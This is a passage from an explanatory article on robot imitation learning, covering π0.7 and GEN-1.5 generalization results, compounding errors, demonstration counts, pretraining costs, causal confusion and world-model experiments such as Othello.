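In a similar case, π0.7 moved food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the direction in its recordings. The scoring is less informative there because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the familiar task also requires. A robot could earn those four points without moving the plate, so partial progress doesn't necessarily mean that it followed the new instruction.

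### Folding a shirt with heavier arms

The shirt-folding test used a different robot for the same task. Most of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from a small robot with two light arms. The researchers had π0.7 control a pair of UR5e industrial arms, with which they had collected no laundry data. These arms are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time.

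For comparison, they asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt with the UR5e arms by remote control. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time. That figure doesn't match a whole number of successes in 30 attempts, but it is close to 24 (80%).

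The comparison is impressive but imprecise. The operators succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, so their underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. They would probably have improved with practice, and the heavy arms are hard to steer by remote control, a handicap that the policy didn't share. The result shows that the policy can transfer a delicate task to a very different machine, but not that π0.7 folds as well as a skilled person.

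π0.7 also changed the grasp. On the small robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the larger UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits their size and position better. Replaying the small robot's joint movements would have put the larger arms in the wrong places, and blending its folding recordings wouldn't obviously produce a vertical grasp either.

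The grasp may still have come from the training data. Physical Intelligence had recorded the UR5e arms doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack and stacking plastic containers, and those recordings very likely contain vertical grasps. π0.7 could have combined the order of the folds from one robot with the way of grasping from the other, which would be a useful kind of recombination. Some of the adaptation may also have come from the image model. Ai and colleagues say that the goal pictures showed grasps and cloth positions suited to the larger robot, and success was higher with the pictures than without them.

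### The air fryer

Ai and colleagues also asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it step by step to grasp the handle, open the drawer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the drawer. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give these instructions. With this model, the robot did about as well as it had with the human coach, and the researchers didn't have to record any new movements by remote control.

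This is an easy way to teach a robot, but calling the result "recombination" suggests that the robot chose the steps and their order, when the coach did. The second model was then trained on the coaching, so its training data included that sequence in words. π0.7 turned each instruction into movement with an unfamiliar appliance, which is still more than the LIBERO models did when their instructions changed.

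People disagree about how unfamiliar the air fryer was to π0.7. Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence searched the training data at length to find out where the model could have learned about air fryers. They found two recordings from a home in which a robot closed one, as well as clips from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. They said that these looked quite different from what their robot had done.

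The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examines the accompanying video. In the DROID footage, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Most of the supposedly new task consists of the same actions with a sweet potato. The article compares this overlap to data contamination in language models, where a test question turns out to have been in the training text.

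The criticism is fair, since the recordings together contained all the main parts of the task. But neither the DROID clip nor the home recordings showed the same robot doing the same thing with the same object, so π0.7 can't simply have replayed one of them. π0.7 also failed on its first attempt and needed a coach. The instruction alone should have been enough if it had effectively stored the whole task, or if it could combine the parts freely. This suggests that it could adapt the separate movements but couldn't reliably put them in order.

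Success dropped from above 90% on many seen tasks to between 60% and 80% on unseen ones. Ai and colleagues concede that "remixing" is possible, so some of the unseen tasks may be more familiar than they look. If so, success on truly new tasks would be lower.

The gap could arise in more than one way. The robot might combine the steps well but carry out each one a little less reliably. In a five-step task, if the success rate at each step falls from 98% to 93%, the success rate for the whole task falls from about 90% to about 70%. Or the robot might fail completely at one unfamiliar step in a few of the tasks. Scores for separate steps would distinguish these explanations better than an overall success rate does.

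### A test with the relatives removed

One experiment with π0.7 gives better evidence of where its abilities come from. Ai and colleagues ranked their robot data by the variety of its tasks, then trained one version of the model without the most varied 20% and another without a random 20%. They tested both on short tasks they had collected no data for, such as scooping rice or wiping a pair of headphones. The version without the most varied data did much worse, although both had trained on the same amount.

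Variety evidently matters for new tasks, as we would expect if the model recombines parts of its demonstrations. However, the most varied recordings are also the most likely to include tasks similar to the test tasks. A household recording of someone wiping a pair of sunglasses, for example, would supply nearly everything needed for the headphones. Removing the varied data removes both the parts the model could recombine and the near-copies it could retrieve, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them it was using.

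A more selective version could. People outside the company would choose a task, say loading an air fryer, before anyone trained the model. Engineers would then search the entire training set for it, using images and motions as well as the written descriptions on which Generalist AI's dustpan search relied. They would train three models, removing the same amount of data from each:

- The first would lose recordings at random.
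- The second would lose every recording of a robot or person putting something into an air fryer or a similar drawer, but would keep examples of opening drawers and of placing objects elsewhere.
- The third would also lose every example of pulling a drawer open.

If only the first model succeeded, the ability would depend on recordings of similar tasks, and the engineers could compare the model's movements with those recordings to see whether it was replaying them or interpolating between them. If the second succeeded as well, it would have combined parts that had never appeared together. Success by the third would be the strongest result, because that model would have found a way to open the drawer that was not in any robot data or human video it had been given. Each model would have to attempt the task without a coach, since otherwise a person would be combining the parts for it. Each would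 also have to make enough attempts for the engineers to tell a real difference from luck.

Training several versions of a large model is expensive but feasible. Ai and colleagues trained eight just to study how data quality affects laundry folding. The pretrained components are a bigger obstacle. π0.7 started from Google's Gemma 3 model, and its goal pictures come from a model pretrained on web images and video. Researchers can't fully search either model's training data, and either set could include someone loading an air fryer. The first clean version of the test will therefore probably have to use simulation, with a model trained from scratch on recordings that anyone can inspect. It could include a check like Singh and Kanjilal's, in which researchers change the information the policy receives about the scene and see whether its movements change to match.

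## How many demonstrations a new task needs, and why

A model trained from scratch for such a test would need many demonstrations. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports that behaviour cloning usually takes hundreds or thousands for a single task. A person can often copy a simple task after seeing it once. The difference comes partly from what happens after a robot's first mistake and partly from what the learner knew before the first demonstration.

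### How one mistake leads to more

Each time a policy departs from the demonstrations, its next action becomes more likely to be wrong, so errors build up. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a policy's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

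The calculation is short. Let a task consist of T decisions, and let ε be the average chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert gets into. Each decision that goes badly costs at most 1. Until its first mistake, the robot is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at decision t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that point. After it, all the remaining decisions may go badly, and there are never more than T of them. Adding up the possibilities gives

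extra cost ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂ + … ) × T = Tε × T = T²ε

At an error rate of 0.01%, a task of 500 decisions could lose up to 25 of them (5%), and a task of 1,000 could lose up to 100 (10%). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that losses do grow this fast in some problems. Driving along a cliff edge would be one, since a single wrong turn spoils everything after it.

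A minute of work at 50 actions a second takes 3,000 actions. Suppose each decision has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the task. A robot that decides on every action separately makes 3,000 decisions and succeeds about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If each decision covers 50 actions, the robot makes only 60 decisions and succeeds about 94% of the time.

This is part of the appeal of action chunks, but the comparison holds only if the error rate per decision stays the same. If planning a whole second of motion is about fifty times as risky as choosing one action, the advantage disappears. A robot that carries out a full second of motion before looking again also can't react if the cup slips. As a compromise, π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 of its 50 planned steps, which in this example would mean 200 or 120 decisions and success rates of 82% or 89%.

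The example also shows why imitation needs such thorough data. To succeed 95% of the time with 3,000 separate decisions, the robot could make only one fatal error in about 58,000 decisions. Learning to recover is an easier way to improve. If the robot made just as many errors but could correct nine out of ten of them, its success rate would rise from 5% to 74%.

### Demonstrations of recovery

Demonstrations that all go well rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game by copying a person. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the person added, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to get back from the edge.

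Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects data on the policy's own mistakes. The current policy drives a lap, and the expert supplies the correct steering at each point. The next policy trains on this data and everything collected before it. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further back. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert's corrections taught them how to get out.

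The extra cost now grows more slowly. Imagine that the policy controls the robot for part of the task and then hands over to the expert. Handing over one decision later changes a single action. That action is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action costs at most u in total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Going from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy takes T such changes, so

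extra cost ≤ uTε

Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it gets into itself, which are the ones DAgger collects. With 3,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.01% and an expert who needs about 10 decisions to correct a mistake, the limit is 3 bad decisions, compared with 900 under the T²ε formula. If nobody can correct the mistake, because the glass has already fallen to the floor, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

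DAgger needs an expert throughout training, and experts find it hard to specify exactly how each joint should move in a situation that the robot's actions led to. A practical substitute is to have an operator take over when the robot starts to fail, which records the recoveries that smooth demonstrations leave out.

### When long tasks need no more data, and when errors explode

The T²ε formula takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how the error rate depends on the data, and found that longer tasks needn't require more demonstrations. They studied policies that maximise the log probability of the recorded actions, the usual objective in behaviour cloning. The log probability of a whole recording is the sum over its actions, so this objective fits whole recordings and limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert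 anywhere in the task. That chance is the same whichever of the two is in control, since they are in identical situations until they first disagree. Their bound is

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, R is the most reward a run can earn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the robot gets 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the length of the task doesn't appear at all. A minute-long recording contains ten times as many examples as a six-second one, so the error rate per decision can fall as tasks get longer. The example with 3,000 decisions didn't allow for this.

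With 1,000 policies to choose from and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the formula gives about 850 as the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall below 10%. A neural network can represent vastly more than 1,000 policies, so the formula is more useful for showing what the number of demonstrations depends on than for predicting it.

The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that the learner uses one set of parameters for the whole task. If operators vary, with some going left round a vase and others right, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking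 robot and an Atari game, and the imitators did no worse as the tasks got longer.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees require the policy to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is possible with words or chess moves but not with joint angles, where 41.26 degrees is a mismatch if the operator chose 41.27. They prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if disturbances die out on their own and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. For example, an error of a tenth of a millimetre that grew by 1% with each action would reach about 15 millimetres after ten seconds at 50 actions a second.

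Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert well. A learner that copies the corrections closely will destabilise one of the systems, and small errors will grow there. In a simulation of a system built this way, even random commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

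The worst result applies to policies that respond smoothly to each situation, with at most fixed random noise. Diffusion policies and action chunks can avoid it. In the simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and less still when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight. The robot doesn't respond to its own errors during a chunk, so it can't amplify them. Varied data can also keep errors small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this works for ordinary behaviour cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

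They designed their system to be difficult. The walking robot also had continuous actions, but it showed no growth in error. Error can therefore grow exponentially in imitation, but it normally does not.

### New places and repeated demonstrations

Varied data matter on real robots too. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined which demonstrations are worth collecting, using more than 40,000 demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 robot trials. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers varied the number of places, objects and repetitions in the training data, then scored each policy with objects or in places that were absent from its training data.

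When each training place had its own object, the scores roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β × placesᵅ

For the mouse task, the score was about 0.93 with 32 places, and the fitted curve predicts 0.99 with 1,191. This makes α about −0.5, so halving the gap to a perfect score takes roughly four times as many places. The prediction is uncertain because it extends a fit to six points out to 37 times the largest number of places tested.

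Repeating the task in the same place stopped helping after about 50 demonstrations. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Lin and colleagues therefore advise recording about 50 demonstrations in each of as many places as possible, with a different object in each place. Four people collected demonstrations this way for two new tasks in one afternoon. The resulting policies folded towels 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90% of the time, in eight places that were not in the training data.

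So the number of demonstrations a task needs depends on how much the places where the robot will work differ from one another. Even the 1,600 demonstrations weren't enough by themselves. The part of the policy that processes images had already been trained on a large image collection, and when the researchers started that part from random parameters instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

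### Pretraining in place of demonstrations

The Toyota Research Institute measured how much a policy gains from robot data on other tasks. It pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. It then fine-tuned the policy on single tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on the same tasks. The people running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing.

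On a new task, setting a breakfast table, the pretrained policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them. The policy trained from scratch was easy to beat, because it completed some of the steps but never finished the task. In five long simulated tasks, the pretrained policy needed less than 30% of the data to do as well as the one trained from scratch.

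Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better than the from-scratch policy on 3 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 in altered ones. Compounding errors would explain this. A robot that strays from one task's demonstrations may end up in a situation similar to one in another task's recordings, which would make a second mistake less likely. But pretraining didn't always help. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the robot using the fine-tuned policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

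The institute also varied the amount of pretraining. When it used only 15% of a task's demonstrations, each addition to the pretraining data improved the results. It concludes that less pretraining may be enough when demonstrations are plentiful. Recordings of other tasks can therefore partly replace recordings of the task itself.

After pretraining on half a million hours of data, Generalist's GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99% success. That is about 120 demonstrations if each takes 30 seconds. The pretraining data contained no robots, so the model had to learn about the robot as well as the task from that hour of data. An earlier model without pretraining succeeded at servicing robot vacuum cleaners only 2% of the time.

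GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row. At a success rate of 99%, the chance of such a run would be about one in 70 million, so GEN-1 must have been considerably more reliable than that on this task. It may have learned from more than smooth demonstrations, since Generalist lists reinforcement learning and human guidance among its methods, and both could have taught it to recover from its own mistakes.

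### One demonstration of a few seconds

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, needed even less data, but its success rates were lower. On Generalist AI's ten short tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time with one brief demonstration in its input. After ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded 83% of the time, though those steps changed its parameters by less than 0.15%. On one task, a single training step on one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5%. Earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task.

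The model's input holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. A demonstration takes up part of that, and the robot's current observations fill the rest. Generalist AI did not train the model to learn from examples in its input. Pretraining used unbroken stretches of activity, with no jump in time like the one between a demonstration and the robot's current observations. One possible explanation for why the model can still learn from a demonstration is that physical work is repetitive. A model that has learned to predict how someone will pack one box from how they packed the last may treat a demonstration as the previous round of the same job.

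Demonstrations can also be combined. Given one recording of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out, the robot did both in order and supplied the movements in between. A demonstration from a simulator worked for some tasks, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. In some cases, the demonstration could be a person doing the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras.

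The model improvised after a little fine-tuning. The version that had learned to sweep with a brush scooped up the block when given a dustpan, and it could also sweep with a banana. The dustpan is much better evidence of a new strategy, because the banana required roughly the same motion as the brush. In another test, after a single training step on recordings with an open bowl, the robot removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl before putting the block in.

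Generalist AI found that the model improvised more after fewer training steps, presumably because it stayed closer to what it had learned in pretraining. More training on a task may therefore make a robot more reliable but less adaptable.

According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, Wired reporters who watched the robots found them inconsistent. The company agreed that skills learned from a demonstration in the input are less robust than trained ones. The tasks are also short, so their success rates don't show how errors compound. A robot that couldn't recover from a failure would complete a chore made up of ten such tasks 16% of the time at 83% success per task, and only 0.5% of the time at 59%.

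Skild AI reports results on longer tasks for its model S1, which takes a video of a person as its demonstration. The tasks, such as repotting a plant, last up to ten minutes and were not in the pretraining data. TecnoAndroid's *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito guardando un solo video* gives a success rate of 66% from one video. Ordinary fine-tuning needed about 380 demonstrations to match that, or 50 to 100 hours of teleoperation for the longest tasks. With 2,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning reached 86%.

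| Model | Data for the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | 1,600 demonstrations in 32 places | About 90% in new places |
| GEN-1, 2026 | About an hour of robot data | 99% on several simple tasks |
| GEN-1.5, 2026 | About 50 short demonstrations | 83% |
| S1, 2026 | One video of a person | 66% |
| GEN-1.5, 2026 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but success rates have generally been lower with less data, and none of these models comes close to 99% success from a single demonstration.

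Some robots need no demonstrations of a task. For example, a person talked π0.7 through loading an air fryer. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes Dream-1, a model that attempts new tasks on robots for which it has no data. The team's previous model needed 30 minutes of recordings from a new robot. Many of the runs Dream Labs shows are hand-picked, so they are evidence that Dream-1 can succeed but not of how often it does.

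### Teaching or reminding

A demonstration can show a robot which task someone wants as well as how to move. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that the instruction "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how to arrange the labels. A single demonstration on the same robot can show all of this. If the robot can already make the movements, that one demonstration may be enough.

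Choosing a known skill takes little information. Suppose GEN-1.5 had a separate skill for each of the 1,891,392 pretraining scenes that its makers searched for the dustpan. Twenty-one yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one, and a few seconds of video can easily contain that much information.

Generalist AI says that learning from so little data is "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows" than to ordinary training. This fits the findings that the model improvises more after less training and that its parameters change little. Skild AI says that the tasks in this and similar work are largely short or already present in the pretraining data. Skild is a competitor, but the point is plausible. Generalist AI didn't deliberately add the test tasks to the pretraining data, but it also didn't choose tasks that were missing from it. The data covers half a million hours of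 people's activities in homes, warehouses and factories, so it very probably includes someone opening a jar.

Demonstrations may do more than remind the model which task to do. If that were all they did, 50 should be little better than one, yet success rose from 59% with one to 83% with 50. The extra demonstrations may have taught the model details of the movement. But the model was given the single demonstration as input and trained on the 50, so the difference in method could also explain the improvement.

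Unusual demonstrations would help to show whether a robot is learning from a demonstration or only being reminded of what it already knows. For example, someone could open a jar by holding the lid still and turning the jar. A robot that was only being reminded would probably turn the lid as usual, while one that was learning would turn the jar.

If the makers are right, their result is still useful, because most household chores are probably close to what such a model has already learned. But in that case, we couldn't infer much from a 59% success rate on those tasks about how many demonstrations the model needs for something unfamiliar, such as tying a surgical knot.

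### Who pays for the pretraining

Whether half a million hours of pretraining belong in the data bill for opening a jar depends on the purpose of the bill. A factory that buys a finished model and wants it to do one more task pays only for the new demonstrations. The company that made the model has to spread the pretraining over all the tasks its customers teach it:

hours per task = pretraining hours / number of tasks + hours of new data

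With half a million hours of pretraining data and one hour of new data per task, the average would be about 50,000 hours per task for ten tasks, but an hour and a half per task for a million. If pretraining saved 50 to 100 hours of teleoperation per task, as in Skild's comparison for its longest tasks, it would take 5,000 to 10,000 tasks to save half a million hours. Recovering the money spent on pretraining data would probably take fewer tasks, since an hour of someone wearing sensors at work should cost less than an hour of teleoperation.

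The argument about curve fitting has to count pretraining, so a model that learns from one demonstration after half a million hours of pretraining doesn't refute the claim that robots need enormous amounts of data. But people also bring earlier experience to a new task. At 16 waking hours a day, a twenty-year-old has had about 117,000 hours of seeing, touching and moving things. Half a million hours is a little over four times that, a far smaller gap than between half a million hours and a single demonstration.

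An hour of childhood differs from an hour of recordings because children feel what they touch, choose what to try next and see the result, while the model's pretraining data show what other people did. Children also learn to talk and to understand other people during the same hours. An adult who had just seen someone open a jar would rarely fail as often as four times in ten. So people still seem to learn more from each hour, even counting their childhood.

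Evolution makes the comparison harder. A newborn foal can stand within an hour or two, so it must inherit much of that ability. But animals inherit a genome, not recordings of what their ancestors did, so hundreds of millions of years of animal movement shouldn't be counted as the foal's training data. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. Generalist's training data run to petabytes, more than a million times as much.

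A genome of that size has room for instructions that build hands, reflexes and a brain that learns quickly, but not for a large library of movements. The genome's closest equivalent in a robot is the design of the hardware, the network and the training method. Engineers also developed these through long trial and error, which is not usually counted as training data.

### How far the number could fall

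Some tasks will always need a demonstration or an instruction, however capable the robot is. For example, a robot can't learn from general experience which shelf a particular family keeps its cups on. Experiments haven't yet settled how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn the movements, because the tasks, robots and pretraining data all differ between models.

The Toyota experiment, which kept the tasks the same and varied the pretraining, could be extended to answer this question. Researchers would fix a success rate, say 95%, and count how many demonstrations each pretrained model needs to reach it. The tasks would range from ones common in the pretraining data, such as opening jars, to ones whose movements are missing from it. Some should last several minutes, so that errors have time to compound. Each policy would need several hundred attempts, because a policy with a true success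 rate of 95% could easily score anywhere from 88% to 100% in 50 attempts.

If more pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed for familiar tasks but not for unfamiliar ones, that would support the idea that demonstrations mostly bring out what the model has already learned, and unfamiliar tasks would still need hundreds of them. If the number also fell steadily for tasks with unfamiliar movements, pretraining would be improving the model's ability to learn, and a handful of demonstrations might eventually be enough for almost anything the robot's hands can physically do.

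## Whether fitting data can teach cause and effect

More demonstrations can help a robot copy an operator's movements more accurately without revealing why the operator made them. A policy that relies on the wrong cue may match the operator almost perfectly on recordings, then fail as soon as it controls the robot. Researchers call this causal confusion, and it is a practical example of Pearl's objection.

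### Braking because the light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

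Suppose a camera in a car takes ten pictures a second for a minute, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, when a pedestrian steps out. The brake light, which is visible in the pictures, comes on one picture after the braking starts and goes off one picture after it stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600 pictures. But a policy that follows this rule never brakes when it controls the car, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes.

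In Pearl's notation, P(brake | light on) is close to 1, while P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching on the light doesn't make a driver brake. Testing the policy on new recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, since the light and braking occur together in those recordings too.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in three Atari games and two simulated control tasks. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations, but let one policy in each pair see the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. That policy either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the actions in unseen recordings more accurately but played worse.

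They also point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where nobody had planted a cue. A policy given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The recent path helps with prediction because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this kind of failure the copycat problem.

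De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that combines fitting with action. They train one network on randomly chosen subsets of the inputs, so it can act as a separate policy for each subset. Ten inputs give 1,024 such policies. To find the inputs that matter, they either let some of these policies control the system and use their scores, or ask an expert what to do where the policies disagree. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither scores nor an expert to consult. Engineers can usually choose the state in which a run starts, and the method uses this to help identify the inputs that the policy shouldn't see.

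### A memory without special remedies

Many robot policies avoid the copycat problem by having no memory and acting only on what the cameras show now. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) added memory to π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7. The policy received up to 54 seconds of past camera images and joint positions, from which it could easily have inferred its own last movement. Without any of the special remedies for causal confusion, it still did as well as the version without memory on difficult tasks that don't require memory, and much better on tasks that do, such as remembering which of four drawers holds an object.

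Torne and colleagues give much of the credit to the pretraining data, which included internet video and robot recordings of varying quality and speed. This is plausible, because repeating the last movement predicts the next one less accurately when operators hesitate, fumble and change direction, so training favours it less.

But the evidence is indirect. A version given memory only in the final stage of training did noticeably worse, but the tasks tested how well it remembered, not whether it repeated its own past actions. A direct test would train the same network, with its memory, on uniform recordings and check whether it learned to repeat its past actions. Action chunks may also have helped, since the last action is a good guess for the next fiftieth of a second but a poor one for the whole next second.

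One part of the memory, the policy's written notes on its progress, did need a remedy for a related problem. When the notes listed every past instruction, the robot did much worse, because "pick up bowl" usually occurs once in a demonstration but many times in a row when a robot keeps missing the bowl. Varied data hadn't removed this harmful difference between the recordings and the robot's own experience. Torne and colleagues solved the problem by training the policy to write short summaries that leave out failed attempts.

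### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of interventions, which are changes such as forcing a quantity to a particular value. The causal model can be worked out exactly from the agent's decisions if they are always the best ones, and approximately if they fall slightly short, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

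The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent predicts whether parcels will arrive damaged and gets a point for each correct prediction. We want to know how often soaking the packaging causes damage, but we can see only the predictions. We tell the agent that someone will deliberately break the contents with probability p, and will otherwise soak the packaging. If soaking damages a fraction q of parcels, the chance of damage is

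p + (1 − p) × q

A perfect agent changes its prediction from "intact" to "damaged" when the probability of damage passes one half. If it changes at p = 0.375, then q, the fraction of parcels that soaking damages, must be 0.2. The agent couldn't have chosen correctly without this information in some form, even though it never stated it. If an imperfect agent changes somewhere between p = 0.35 and p = 0.40, we can conclude that q is between 0.17 and 0.23. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the rest of the model, including links between things the agent can't observe.

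The proof makes demanding assumptions. The agent must do well after every mixture of such changes to every relevant part of its environment, although it may know which change has occurred. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, and the proof excludes a few finely balanced cases. The most important restriction for robots is that the agent's decision must not change any part of the environment that affects the result. Predicting damage to a parcel meets this condition, but gripping the parcel doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

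The theorem doesn't show that any existing system has a causal model. It applies only to systems that adapt well enough to changes, which clearly excludes the robot policies whose success fell to zero when researchers swapped the positions of objects. A system that adapts to fewer changes than the theorem requires may have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't establish which part.

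The result also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data are compatible with several causal models, the agent can't learn the right one and therefore can't adapt reliably. The result supports Pearl's view that robust behaviour requires causal knowledge. But it also means nobody has to program that knowledge in, because a fitted system that adapted widely enough would have to contain it. Experiments are needed to find out whether fitting produces any such knowledge in practice.

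### A board inferred from lists of moves

Two groups of experiments have examined what a network learns about a process when it trains only to predict the results. The first uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules.

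On new games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't memorised the games. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the model was trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler code, in which the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. A probe for this code reaches 99.6% accuracy using only weighted sums. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026)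 measured how much of this accuracy was possible without working out which discs had changed colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal activity to change the colour of one disc in its representation of the board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed direction to the activity at each layer. These edits are interventions in Pearl's sense, and they show that the board representation helps cause the predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard,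 2025) reports that seven different language models also learned the layout of the board.

So learning to predict moves can teach a network about the process that produces them, as well as which moves tend to follow which. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network has learned a representation of the board and uses it, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't by itself justify broader claims about understanding. *MetaOthello* (2026) similarly distinguishes a representation of the hidden state from an explicit model of how that state will change.

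The representation can also be unreliable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games was much more consistent. Random play covers a wider range of positions, but there were also more than a hundred times as many random games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount. Even when trained on random games, the network gives illegal moves a total probability of about 7% near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, it often computes which moves are legal before it has computed the whole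 board, presumably by a shortcut.

Causes are also unusually easy to learn from recordings of Othello games. The list of moves completely determines the board, so no unrecorded influence can distort what the network learns. The moves were also chosen at random, much like grips chosen by coin toss. Robot demonstrations usually have neither advantage.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The second group of experiments concerns planetary orbits. Kepler described these as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Newton explained them by a force between planet and sun, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force. They simulated 10 million solar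 systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions. For new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

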